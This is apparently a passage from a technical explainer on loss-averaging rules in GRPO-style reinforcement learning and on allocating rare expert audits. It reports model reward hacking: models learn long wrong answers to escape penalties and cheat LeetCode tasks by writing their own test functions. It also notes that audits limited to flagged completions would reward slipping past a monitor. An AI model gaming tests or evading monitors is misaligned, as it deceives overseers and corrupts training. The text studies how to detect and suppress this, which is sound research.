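$$J_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \frac{1}{GK}\sum_{i=1}^{G} M_i.$$

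GRPO averages the token losses within each completion and then averages over completions. DAPO adds up the token losses from all completions and divides by the total number of tokens. Dr. GRPO divides the sum by a constant $K$ instead. Liu and colleagues suggest setting $K$ to the generation budget, the maximum number of tokens allowed in a completion, but any other constant also works and changes only the size of the gradient.

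At the first update after sampling, the gradients of a completion's token terms add up to its advantage times its score. All three gradients therefore have the form $\sum_i w_i \hat A_i s_i$, with

$$w_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G|o_i|}, \qquad w_i^{\text{DAPO}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j |o_j|}, \qquad w_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \frac{1}{GK}.$$

The plain policy gradient has $w_i = 1/G$. Dr. GRPO's weight differs only by the constant $K$, which the learning rate can absorb. DAPO gives every completion in a group the same weight, but that weight varies between groups. A prompt whose completions average 4,000 tokens gets an eighth of the weight of one whose completions average 500. GRPO's weight also varies within the group.

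The log-probability of a completion is a sum over its tokens, and the policy gradient uses the whole sum, so longer completions contribute more terms. Averaging over those terms, as GRPO does, no longer gives the gradient of expected reward, though it may seem fairer because each completion gets equal total weight.

### What dividing by length rewards

Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's rule trains the model to give short right answers and long wrong ones. Each token gets a larger update in a short answer than in a long one, whether the update rewards a right answer or penalizes a wrong one.

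The policy gradient identity makes this precise. If the baseline $b$ is held fixed, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-b}{|o|}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\Big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-b}{|o|}\Big].$$

Each update therefore acts as if the reward were $(R-b)/|o|$. With a baseline of 0.5, a right answer gets an effective reward of 0.001 at 500 tokens and 0.00006 at 8,000, while a wrong answer gets −0.001 and −0.00006. Training would penalize the long wrong answer less than the short one, although both earn a true reward of 0.

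*DAPO* argues against the same rule because it gives little weight to each step of a good solution that runs to thousands of tokens, so the model is slow to learn the patterns that made the solution succeed. Very long completions also often contain gibberish and repetition, which the rule penalises too weakly. With token averaging, a pattern that raises or lowers the reward gets the same weight per token in a long completion as in a short one.

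The formula doesn't imply that GRPO makes all completions longer. Consider parameters that change the length of answers but not whether they are right. Their plain policy gradient is zero. With 0/1 rewards, a success rate of $\mu$ and a baseline equal to $\mu$, GRPO's rule gives them the expected update

$$\mu(1-\mu)\,\nabla\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{|o|}\,\big|\,\text{right}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{|o|}\,\big|\,\text{wrong}\big]\Big).$$

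If right and wrong answers have the same length and their lengths change together, the two terms cancel. If right answers have 500 tokens and wrong ones have 2,000, the difference is 1/500 − 1/2,000 = 0.0015. Making every answer 10% longer reduces it to 0.00136, so training shortens them all. Wrong answers get longer only to the extent that the model can change their length separately, for instance by adding filler when it can't solve the problem.

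This may explain why researchers describe the bias in opposite directions. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) applies GRPO to a vision model that lists the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter lists are more likely to have positive advantages, and dividing by length also enlarges their updates, so the model learns to list fewer objects. *Falcon Perception-HD* fixes this by dividing by a constant instead, as in Dr. GRPO. *What Broke &amp; Why* gives the opposite advice, which is to switch to averaging within each completion if completions grow while accuracy stays flat. Long completions do have more influence under token averaging, as the guide argues, but they have the same extra influence in the gradient of expected reward.

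### A long failure in an audited group

Suppose an expert audits one completion in a group of eight and finds that it is wrong. The other seven have 500 tokens each. The table shows the weight on the audited completion's score if it has 8,000 tokens, and if the same failure had taken only 500:

| Rule | 8,000 tokens | 500 tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each completion (GRPO) | 1/64,000 | 1/4,000 | 16 |
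| Token average over the group (DAPO) | 1/11,500 | 1/4,000 | 2.9 |
| Fixed constant (Dr. GRPO) | 1/(8$K$) | 1/(8$K$) | 1 |

With token averaging, the ratio depends on how many other tokens the divisor counts. Some programs divide by the number of tokens in the whole batch instead of the group. In a batch of 128 groups whose other completions all have 500 tokens, the long failure raises the total from 512,000 to 519,500, so the ratio falls to 1.015.

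When an expert audits only one of a group's eight completions, every term in the group's update is proportional to that completion's reward. The completion's length then determines how much weight its verdict gets relative to the nine or so other verdicts in the batch. If the expert had graded all eight completions, the other seven verdicts would also affect the group's update.

A completion's length can therefore outweigh the severity of its fault. Suppose one audit finds a minor fault, worth −1 relative to the baseline, in a 500-token completion, and another finds a fault ten times as bad in an 8,000-token completion. GRPO divides each value by the completion's length, so the per-token penalties are −1/500 = −0.002 and −10/8,000 = −0.00125, and the severe fault gets the smaller one. With token averaging inside each group of eight, the severe fault's penalty is 3.5 times as large as the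 minor fault's, and with a fixed constant it is ten times as large. Even if a developer preserves the size of an audited reward throughout the advantage calculation, averaging the loss can still remove it.

Inverse-probability weighting doesn't compensate for answer length. The weights of 20 and 100 in the earlier example correct only for how often experts check short and long answers. GRPO's rule then divides each answer's reward by its length, so the divisor for an 8,000-token answer is 16 times that for a 500-token one. This is a bigger problem if reading time grows with length, because the verdicts that take experts longest then have the least effect.

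GRPO's rule also changes the balance between the audited completion and the unaudited ones. At a 1% audit rate with zero fill, a reward of −1 gives centred advantages of −87.5 for the audited completion and +12.5 for each of the others. Multiplied by GRPO's weights, these become −0.0014 for the 8,000-token failure and +0.0031 for each 500-token completion. Training therefore raises the log-probability of each unaudited completion with more than twice the weight it uses to lower the failure's. With either of the other rules, the failure has seven times the weight of each unaudited completion. Dividing by the group standard deviation scales all eight advantages equally, so these ratios don't change.

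### Audits that mostly find faults

Experts often audit to catch faults, so a natural reward scale is −1 for a faulty completion and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of all completions are faulty, whatever their length, and the program uses these rewards without a baseline. Under GRPO's rule, the average penalty per token is −0.5/500 = −0.001 for a 500-token completion and −0.00006 for an 8,000-token one. The model can avoid most of the penalty by writing longer completions, without making fewer mistakes.

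Centring on the group mean of all recorded rewards removes this incentive on average, because training also raises the probability of the unread completions. In the earlier section on centring, such pushes averaged zero because scores average zero. Scores divided by length do not:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{s}{|o|}\Big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|o|}\Big].$$

Raising the probability of unread completions therefore favours short ones. If the fault rate is the same at every length, this exactly offsets the weak penalty on long failures. But the two effects come from different completions, so they cancel only over many audits. On average, the bias that Liu and colleagues describe remains, with faulty completions becoming longer and sound ones shorter.

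The offset fails if the baseline differs from the mean reward. If the mean reward is $\mu$, a baseline $b$ adds $(\mu - b)\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[1/|o|]$ to the expected update, so a baseline that is too high lengthens completions. The earlier formula, which stops the spillover by computing the baseline from proxy rewards alone, can have this problem. Suppose an automatic test passes 90% of completions and an expert would pass only 50%. The average advantage is about −0.4 at every length, which GRPO's rule divides by length to give −0.0008 per token at 500 tokens and −0.00005 at 8,000. Training therefore still favors longer completions, even if every audit is accurate. Dividing by a fixed constant instead removes the term, because plain scores average zero, so a developer who uses a proxy-only baseline should also use a fixed constant.

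Two experiments show that completions can become longer when long failures go unpunished. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tried a published method for shortening completions, which samples 16 per prompt and trains only on the eight shortest. On both models they tried, completions became longer than with DAPO's standard training. They suggest this happened because the model no longer learned from its long wrong answers. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, tested a DAPO option that ignores the loss of any completion cut off at the length limit. It produced the longest completions of the DAPO variants they compared. Experts who never read long completions would similarly leave long wrong answers out of training.

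### The noise from long completions

Giving long completions their full weight makes the gradient noisier. A score has one term per token, so if the terms are uncorrelated and similar in size, its variance grows in proportion to length. To check this, He and colleagues generated 128 answers to one mathematics question with Qwen2.5-7B. The squared distance between an answer's gradient and the average gradient, measured in the last layer's attention weights, rose roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

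They then compared the rules by relative noise, the standard deviation of the gradient divided by the size of its mean. If $V$ is the variance per token, the relative noise of a fully graded group is

$$\Big(\sum_i \frac{1}{|o_i|}\Big)^{-1/2}\frac{\sqrt V}{\lVert\nabla J\rVert} \ \text{ for GRPO}, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i |o_i|}}{G}\,\frac{\sqrt V}{\lVert\nabla J\rVert} \ \text{ for DAPO and Dr. GRPO}.$$

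The GRPO value is never the larger of the two, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For one completion of 8,000 tokens and seven of 500, the first factor is 8.4 for GRPO and 13.4 for DAPO and Dr. GRPO, so the latter two would need about 2.5 times as many such groups for the same precision. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes Dr. GRPO as having lower bias but higher variance.

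This calculation treats lengths as fixed and assumes that a completion's expected gradient is the same whatever its length. That assumption is generally false because length is part of what the model generates. For example, a model that writes longer completions when it is wrong has different expected gradients at 500 and 8,000 tokens. Under He and colleagues' assumption, GRPO's bias only makes updates smaller as completions grow, which slows later training, so their table does not show the preference for long wrong answers.

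When audits are rare, a single long completion can account for most of the noise. Suppose a batch has ten audits with advantages of equal size, nine on completions of 500 tokens and one on a completion of 8,000. If the loss is divided by a fixed constant, and we ignore the unaudited completions, the long one contributes 8,000/12,500 = 64% of the variance. Under GRPO's rule it contributes 0.7%. A developer who cares only about stability would prefer the lower figure, but GRPO's rule reaches it by giving the verdict on the long completion very little weight.

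A better fill value reduces the noise without this loss. The value can depend on length, because the weighted correction keeps the average equal to the true reward whatever the fill value is. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time at 500 tokens and 40% of the time at 8,000. Entering 0.9 for every completion gives the long ones a mean squared error of 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49. Entering 0.4 for the long ones lowers their error to 0.24, which roughly halves the audit noise for the completions where it is greatest.

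### Effects on length and accuracy in training

The length curves in the original Dr. GRPO experiments fit the length-bias argument, but those runs changed the length divisor and the standard deviation divisor together, so they don't isolate the effect of the length divisor. Comparisons with PPO don't isolate it either. Liu and colleagues found that five popular open-source PPO implementations for language models also divided by completion length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where texts fill a context of fixed length and the division is harmless. Researchers who saw completions grow under PPO may therefore have been using the same length-dependent weights.

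Nohara and colleagues changed only how the loss is averaged. With GRPO's rule and with another method that divides by length, Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained unstably and its wrong answers became much longer than its right ones. Both methods were stable with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model. They attribute the difference to how much completions of the same prompt vary in length. At the start of training, the standard deviation of these lengths was 1.10 times their mean in the first model and 0.45 times in the second. These results support the claim about wrong answers, but only for a model whose completion lengths vary widely.

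In DAPO's ablation, adding token averaging raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 41% to 42%, the smallest gain of any step. A penalty for overlong completions was already in place, so token averaging had less left to correct. *DAPO* also credits token averaging with more stable training and healthier growth in completion length.

Across the models that Nohara and colleagues trained, accuracy usually rose with average completion length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 24.7% with a length penalty, at about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% without one, at over 12,000. But the model's most frequent answer kept becoming more accurate as length increased, even where average accuracy did not improve. A developer who wants shorter completions can add an adjustable length penalty to the reward, which is easier to control than the side effect that loss averaging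 has on length.

Four works compared the rules on accuracy with the rest of the method unchanged. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and on Countdown, with at most 3,072 tokens per completion. They used the same standardised advantages for all three rules. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, trained on mathematics with at most 2,048 tokens. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, trained two models for 500 steps with groups of 16 and averaged six mathematics and coding benchmarks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARLArena*, trained agents that act over many turns. The table gives a selection of their results, in percent:

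| Source | Model and test | Average within completions | Token average | Fixed constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 3B, Countdown | 81.1 | 80.0 | 78.1 |
| He and colleagues | 7B, Countdown | 82.7 | 80.4 | 79.0 |
| He and colleagues | 7B, mathematics | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, *λ-GRPO* | 1.5B, mathematics | 35.9 | 36.5 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, *λ-GRPO* | 7B, mathematics | 51.8 | 51.9 | – |
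| Huang and colleagues | 7B, final step, Polaris data | 31.7 | 32.9 | – |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.7B, final step, Polaris data | 46.1 | 43.5 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, *ARLArena* | 4B, simulated household tasks | 72.6 | 62.4 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, *ARLArena* | 4B, AIME 2024, four attempts | 27.6 | 50.0 | – |

No rule is best on every task, and several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The largest is in *ARLArena*, where averaging within completions nearly halved the AIME score but helped on household tasks. *ARLArena* attributes this to mathematical solutions varying more in length, from brief answers to extended reasoning. He and colleagues found that averaging within completions did better on Countdown, where many completions exceeded the length limit. They attribute this to noise in the other two methods. Runs with token averaging or a fixed constant typically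 had spikes in the randomness of the model's output, often followed by drops in accuracy.

Huang and colleagues propose that token averaging should do better when completion lengths vary widely, and that averaging within completions should do better when wrong answers are much longer than right ones. Their 7-billion-parameter model had the wider variation in length, and their 1.7-billion-parameter model had the larger gap between wrong and right answers, which matches the two rows above. The pattern did not hold for the larger model on their other training set, where its final accuracy was 34.5% with averaging within completions and 33.6% with token averaging.

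They also interpret the training loss as evidence of bias. Under token averaging, the loss drifted far above zero, while under the other rule it stayed close to zero. But when all probability ratios equal 1, the token-averaged objective is simply

$$\frac{\sum_i \hat A_i\,|o_i|}{\sum_i |o_i|},$$

which is negative whenever the completions with negative advantages are longer. The loss, its negative, is then positive even if the gradient points in exactly the right direction. What Huang and colleagues call a coupling between sign and length is likewise present in the plain policy gradient. It is a bias only by their standard, under which right and wrong answers should have equal weight per completion.

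The better way to average may also depend on the type of model. In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu and colleagues found that token averaging improved accuracy and speed for the base version of Qwen3-8B, especially on hard problems. For the version trained to follow instructions, averaging within completions was better on most datasets. This agrees with Nohara and colleagues' finding that a base model's completions vary more in length, although the two teams used different models.

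At the largest scale, the choice of averaging rule hardly mattered. Khatri and colleagues compared GRPO's rule with token averages over each prompt's group and over the whole batch. They adopted the group average because it had the highest projected accuracy. When they restored GRPO's rule in their final recipe, the projected limit on accuracy stayed within their error margin, as it had when they changed the divisor. Their program also interrupted the model's reasoning after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens, which prevented the extreme lengths at which the rules differ most.

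All these runs graded every completion. They show that the choice of averaging method often matters little when a batch has hundreds of verdicts, so they are weak evidence about a batch with ten.

### Newer rules and rare audits

Three of these works also propose rules of their own. He and colleagues' VL Norm gives completion $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{K}\,\frac{|o_i|^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j |o_j|^{-\alpha}},$$

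where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$ this is Dr. GRPO's rule, and at $\alpha = 1$ it has the lowest variance under their assumptions. Averaged over Countdown and mathematics with both model sizes, it scored 69.1% at $\alpha = 1$, against 68.0% for GRPO's rule and 66.2% for a fixed constant. When they put it into DAPO, the 3-billion-parameter model needed 375 steps on Countdown to reach the accuracy that DAPO reached in 1,000.

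He et al. call the rule unbiased because the weights in each group add up to a constant. A constant sum makes it unbiased only if the expected gradient does not depend on length. Within a group, the weights at $\alpha = 1$ have the same proportions as GRPO's, so long wrong answers are still penalized less per token than short ones. In the audit example, the 8,000-token failure gets about a fourteenth of the weight it would have had at 500 tokens.

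Huang and colleagues' Balanced Aggregation separates the completions with positive advantages from those with negative ones, averages the loss over the tokens in each set, and weights each average by the set's share of completions. Of the three rules they compared, it had the highest average accuracy over four settings at the end of training (40.2%, against 39.3% for GRPO's rule and 38.4% for token averaging). But a lone audited failure is the only completion with a negative advantage, so each of its 8,000 tokens has a weight of 1/8 × 1/8,000 = 1/64,000, the same as under GRPO.

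Balanced Aggregation also makes the weights depend on the audits. If the expert had instead found a fault in one of the 500-token completions, the unread 8,000-token completion would have been in the positive set, with a weight of about 1/12,600. As a result, inverse-probability weighting no longer gives the correct gradient on average.

*λ-GRPO* learns during training whether to favour long or short completions. It standardises the lengths in each group, maps them to numbers near 1, raises these to a power $\lambda$, and converts the results into weights applied on top of token averaging. A positive $\lambda$ favours long completions and a negative one favours short completions. The learned weights raised average accuracy over GRPO by 1.0 to 1.9 points. They are also mild. In the audit example, the long completion would have about 1.4 times the weight of its neighbours at $\lambda = 1$ and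 about three quarters of their weight at $\lambda = -1$. But $\lambda$ is adjusted to reduce the training loss, which depends on the recorded rewards. With ten audits per batch, a few verdicts on unusually long or short completions could determine which lengths the model learns to favour.

For graded audits on completions of very different lengths, dividing by a fixed constant is therefore the safest choice, with a good fill value to limit the noise. The constant should not change during the run. If it is tied to the generation budget and the developer doubles that budget halfway through, every gradient halves, but the reference-model penalty halves only if it is inside the same sum. A token average over the whole batch is a close substitute, as long as the program counts tokens across all devices rather than on each one. If completions have similar lengths, all these rules give nearly the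 same relative weights, and the developer can keep whichever one the training program already uses.

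## Deciding which completions in a group to audit

When audits are rare and random, nearly every audited completion is the only one audited in its group. A developer can instead choose which completions to audit. An expert with time for 64 checks could read all eight completions for eight prompts, two for each of 32 prompts, or one for each of 64. This choice determines which baseline is available, how many prompts the update covers, and how much harm dividing by the group standard deviation can do.

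### Three ways to spend 64 audits

Suppose there is no proxy reward and the program uses only the audited completions. With $n$ audits on a prompt and a leave-one-out baseline, the prompt's update is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big)s_i = \binom{n}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12(R_i-R_j)(s_i-s_j).$$

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* proves this identity. The right-hand side is an average over pairs of completions. Each pair's term raises the probability of the better completion and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the difference between their rewards.

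| Audits per prompt | Prompts | Baseline | Update from one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | Average of the other seven verdicts | Average of 28 pair terms |
| 2 | 32 | The other verdict | $\tfrac12(R_1-R_2)(s_1-s_2)$ |
| 1 | 64 | A value $b$ from outside the group | $(R-b)\,s$ |

If the program subtracts the ordinary mean of two audited rewards, the advantages are $+(R_1-R_2)/2$ and $-(R_1-R_2)/2$. The update is then half as large as in the table, which a larger learning rate can offset. If only one completion is audited, there is no second reward to compare it with, and subtracting the mean would make its advantage zero, as shown earlier.

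In all three designs, the program needs to generate only the 64 completions that the expert will read. Without a proxy, the other completions in a group of eight would add only spillover noise.

### Noise and prompt coverage

Fully audited groups produce 224 pairs from 64 audits, but pairs in the same group share completions. If rewards and scores are unrelated, the 28 pairs in one group are only as precise as seven pairs that share no completions. Eight full groups are then as precise as 56 such pairs. The paired design produces only 32, but it covers four times as many prompts.

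To compare the designs, let $v$ be the average variance of rewards within a prompt and $u$ the variance of the prompts' mean rewards. Let $d$ measure how much the gradients of different prompts disagree: it is their mean squared distance from the average gradient, divided by the mean squared size of a score. If the size of a score is unrelated to reward and the average gradient is small, the variance of the update is proportional to

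$$\underbrace{\tfrac{50}{7}d + \tfrac{8}{7}v}_{\text{eight full groups}}, \qquad \underbrace{2d + 2v}_{\text{32 pairs}}, \qquad \underbrace{v + u}_{\text{64 single audits}}.$$

The last expression assumes that $b$ is the average reward over all prompts. The table applies the formulas to pass/fail rewards. In the first column, the model solves every prompt half the time. In the other two, it solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time.

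| Design | $v=0.25$, $u=0$, $d=0.005$ | $v=0.09$, $u=0.16$, $d=0.001$ | $v=0.09$, $u=0.16$, $d=0.025$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight full groups | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 32 pairs | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 64 single audits, one baseline for all prompts | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 64 single audits, each prompt's success rate known | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Single audits work best when all prompts are about equally hard, because one baseline then suits them all. Full groups work best when difficulty varies but the prompts' gradients are similar. Pairs work best only if $d$ is above $v/6$ and $u$ is above $v+2d$, so prompts must differ a lot in both difficulty and gradient. Under these assumptions, $d$ can't exceed $v$. It is probably much lower in a language model, whose completions differ in many ways unrelated to reward, so full groups should usually give less noisy updates than pairs.

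The last row shows how much a good baseline helps. If the developer already has $k$ verdicts on a prompt and the model has changed little since, a new audit has a noise level of $v(1+1/k)$. So with seven earlier verdicts, a single audit is as precise as one in a full group, without giving up any prompts. With zero fill and no baseline, the figure would be 0.50 in every column.

An expert may need less time to audit several completions for one prompt than to audit the same number spread across different prompts, because much of the time can go into understanding the problem, which happens only once per prompt. If each further completion for the same prompt takes a quarter as long as the first, the time needed for 64 single audits is enough for 51 pairs or 23 full groups.

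The formulas describe a single update, but having too few prompts can also be a problem over a whole training run. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the model learned nothing from GRPO on 30 prompts and began to learn only with 1,000. The suggested explanation is that the model saw each of the 30 prompts about 80 times, so most groups soon had equal rewards. The experiment did not measure how many groups had equal rewards.

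### Group division with full groups and pairs

Choosing whole groups at random leaves the ordinary GRPO calculation intact. The mean and standard deviation come entirely from expert verdicts, and the audit draw decides only whether the group takes part. If $Z_g$ is 1 when the expert audits group $g$, and $q_g$ is the probability of that, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{Z_g}{q_g}\hat A_i\Big] = \hat A_i.$$

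The weight multiplies the advantages after normalization. If only one completion were audited, weighting at this stage could not recover the size of its reward, but here normalization has not mixed verdicts with fill values. If every group has the same chance of being audited, the weight is a constant and can be folded into the learning rate.

With pass/fail rewards, the only remaining distortion is GRPO's usual difficulty weighting, which is mild in groups of eight. Graded rewards can still favour the wrong completions, as they can in any GRPO run where every completion is scored. In the earlier coding example, shortcut A occasionally destroys data, and the careful method B is better on average. If the model uses each method half the time and an expert reads all eight completions, dividing by the group's standard deviation still gives A an average advantage about 0.56 higher than B's. With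 centring alone, A's average advantage is about 4 lower than B's.

In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference in reward into advantages of +1 and −1 (±0.71 with the sample formula). *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. As a pair, the two completions have advantages that differ by 2. In a group with two others that earned 0.3 and −0.2, their advantages differ by only about 0.9. Rewards of 1.0 and −100 would also give a pair advantages that differ by 2, so the severity of a fault is lost, as it is with a lone audit.

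For pass/fail rewards, however, pairs remove the difficulty weighting. Two different verdicts always have the same standard deviation, so dividing by it only doubles the centred advantages. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) prove in *It Takes Two* that a completion's average advantage is then its reward minus the success rate, with no factor for difficulty. With graded verdicts, division preserves only which completion in a pair is better, so a developer should centre the pair without dividing. A developer who divides anyway could just ask the expert which completion is better.

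### Auditing suspicious completions

Random selection spends most audits on completions that are probably fine. Suppose an automatic test has passed a set of completions and a monitor flags a tenth of them. An expert would reject 40% of the flagged completions and 1% of the others, and can read 1% of the total. The program uses the weighted correction $h_i + (R_i-h_i)/p_i$. The table compares four ways to assign the audit probabilities:

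| Rule | Flagged | Unflagged | Average variance from the audit draw | Mistakes with no chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same probability for all | 1% | 1% | 4.9 | 0% |
| Proportional to risk | 8.2% | 0.20% | 4.9 | 0% |
| Proportional to the square root of risk | 4.1% | 0.65% | 2.3 | 0% |
| Flagged only | 10% | 0% | 0.36 | 18% |

Auditing in proportion to risk finds many more mistakes but doesn't reduce the variance at all. The expert seldom audits unflagged completions, so each mistake found among them has a weight of 490. If scores are of similar size, auditing in proportion to the square root of risk gives the lowest variance of any rule that leaves every completion some chance of an audit. In this example it halves the variance, so the expert needs half as many audits.

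Auditing only flagged completions has the lowest variance in the table, but it estimates the wrong quantity. Unflagged mistakes always keep their full proxy reward, so training would suppress flagged mistakes and leave the rest, which amounts to rewarding the model for getting past the monitor. Giving every completion even a small minimum probability of being audited prevents this on average, though the rare corrections will be large.

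For each completion, the program has to record the proxy score and the audit probability used at the draw, before the verdict is known. Recomputing the probability later with an updated monitor would give the wrong weight. The program should apply the weight to the reward correction before centring, and should not divide by the group standard deviation afterwards. Li and colleagues, whose Countdown-Code experiment appeared earlier, prove that with centring alone, the expected update depends only on each completion's own audit probability and on the correction, so auditing completions together or separately changes only the noise.

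This scheme fails if an expert who finds one cheat goes on to read the rest of the group. The chance that a given completion gets read then depends on whether the others are cheats, which the developer doesn't know unless the expert reads them. The simplest solution is to use only the first round of audits for weighted training, and to use the follow-up audits for other purposes, such as improving the monitor for later batches.

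If the program compares only audited completions with each other, it must divide each pair term by the probability that the expert audits both. *PAIR* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule for a program that reduces generation by starting many completions and finishing only a random selection. If the expert audits two completions independently, with probabilities of 5% and 1%, their pair term gets a weight of 2,000. Every pair must also have some chance of being audited. If the expert always reads the most suspicious completion in a group of eight and one random other, 21 of the 28 pairs can never occur, so the weighted pair average is biased. The same audits work with weighted corrections to individual rewards, because the most suspicious completion is always read and each of the other seven has a one-in-seven chance.

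### Experiments with targeted audits

Li and colleagues compared further selection rules on the LeetCode task described earlier, where a model can cheat by supplying its own test function. They used 16 completions per prompt and divided by the group standard deviation. The audit rate was again a third of passes in most runs, and a detected cheat again had a reward of −2.5 in the unweighted runs below:

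| Selection | Weighted | Cheating in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 53% |
| Random single completions | No | 46–56% |
| Random whole groups | No | 36–52% |
| Random whole groups | Yes | Below 2% in two runs, 3.4% in another |
| Whole groups with the fewest passes first | No | 0–0.2% |

The two rows for random whole groups show that weighting mattered more than the choice of whole groups. The weighted version starts with the advantages from the weaker test. If a group is audited, it then adds the resulting change in that group's advantages, divided by the group's audit probability. Li and colleagues credit this method to Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman.

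The last row has no weights and leaves some groups out, so its average update is biased. It works because an undetected cheat gets the largest advantage in groups with few passes. In a group of 16, that advantage is 3.75 if the cheat is the only pass, 0.97 if it is one of eight, and 0.25 if it is one of 15. Auditing the groups with few passes first therefore removes the strongest reinforcement of cheating, and it needed about half as many labels as auditing random groups.

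The same rule, auditing the groups with the fewest passes, failed when a detected cheat received only the reward of an ordinary failure. Cheating spread to groups in which most completions passed, which the rule never audited. The share of cheats in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%. Auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes left 46% cheating, no better than auditing eight random groups (42%). With the −2.5 penalty, the rule worked when it checked 20% of passes but failed at 10%, leaving 40% and 45% cheating in two runs.

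On Countdown-Code, the unbiased corrections ended with lower accuracy on new problems than the fewest-passes rule, by 6 to 12 percentage points for weighted single audits and 8 to 11.5 points for weighted whole groups. A full audit with the same average update as the weighted whole groups stayed within about two points of the rule, so the loss came from noise and from how the audits were allocated. In one run, giving groups with few passes a higher audit probability, while keeping every group's probability at 10% or more, recovered 6.8 of the lost points. Li and colleagues chose those probabilities with 5,250 extra labels, more than three times the 1,498 used in training, so the saving depends on being able to reuse them.

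If the program divides by the standard deviation, auditing whole groups is not always better than auditing single completions. In two paired runs with a penalty of −11.5 and unweighted random audits of 40% of passes, auditing single completions led to 39 and 32 points less cheating than auditing whole groups. A heavily penalised completion raises its group's standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages of undetected cheats in the same group. This helped because most of those advantages were undeserved, but it would shrink a deserved advantage just as much.

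### Experiments on group size and label budgets

Wu and colleagues tested whether groups of two can replace groups of 16 when every completion has a pass/fail reward. They trained three models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and measured accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Groups of two kept 98.1% of the average performance with an eighth of the completions and 21% of the training time. Some results were worse, such as on AMC, where one 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.8% with groups of two and 69.7% with groups of 16.

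The method reduces the number of completions generated, and an answer key supplied the grades. If an expert had to grade each completion, the number of grades needed would also fall by seven eighths. But the results do not show that 32 pairs beat eight full groups, because the runs with larger groups used eight times as many grades. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) likewise finds that groups of eight generally did better than groups of up to 128, in classical reinforcement learning environments without language models. More frequent updates explain part of that advantage.

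Several methods choose completions without saving any expert time. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) saves computation during generation by varying the number of completions per prompt, since eight can be too many for an easy question and too few for a hard one. The method in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, described earlier, saves computation only during the update.

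Research on label budgets is usually about selecting prompts. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) tested training on 10% of the available prompts, chosen by how often the model solved them before training. On GSM8K, training on the hardest tenth raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 34 points, compared with 29 for a random tenth and 3 for the easiest. For Phi-4, the hardest tenth was only one point better than a random tenth. The hard prompts kept producing groups with both right and wrong answers. Rewards were unequal in 34% of Qwen3-4B's training steps with the hardest prompts, compared with 4% with the easiest.

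As Pikus and colleagues ran it, this selection reduces the training data needed but not the labels. They measured difficulty by grading five completions for each of the 7,473 GSM8K problems, about 37,000 grades in all. Grading is cheap with an answer key. With expert audits, finding the hard prompts could cost more than training on them, so a developer would need an estimate of difficulty that requires no audits, such as a proxy's pass rate.

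Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, do reduce the number of labels. Their program generates answers to every prompt, buys the correct answer for 20% of prompts, and can use the model's most common answer as a substitute label for the rest. One correct answer grades all completions of a prompt, so each purchase is a whole-group audit for the price of one label. Their method, CARE, trains small classifiers to predict which substitute labels are wrong and how much a correction would change the group's advantages. It buys labels where the predicted change is largest, keeps the substitute labels that seem reliable, and drops the remaining prompts. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

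| Labels | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, most varied answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20%, CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |

Choosing the prompts with the most varied answers, a standard measure of uncertainty, did slightly worse than random choice for the two smaller models and 1.4 points better for the largest, but trailed CARE at every size. This rule misses some of the most damaging errors because a model that repeats the same wrong answer shows little variation. But the comparison favours CARE, because the other methods trained on every substitute label, including the wrong ones. They did better when trained only on the labels they had requested, so part of CARE's gain comes from discarding bad labels. CARE also uses no inverse-probability weights, so its choice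 of prompts changes the training objective.

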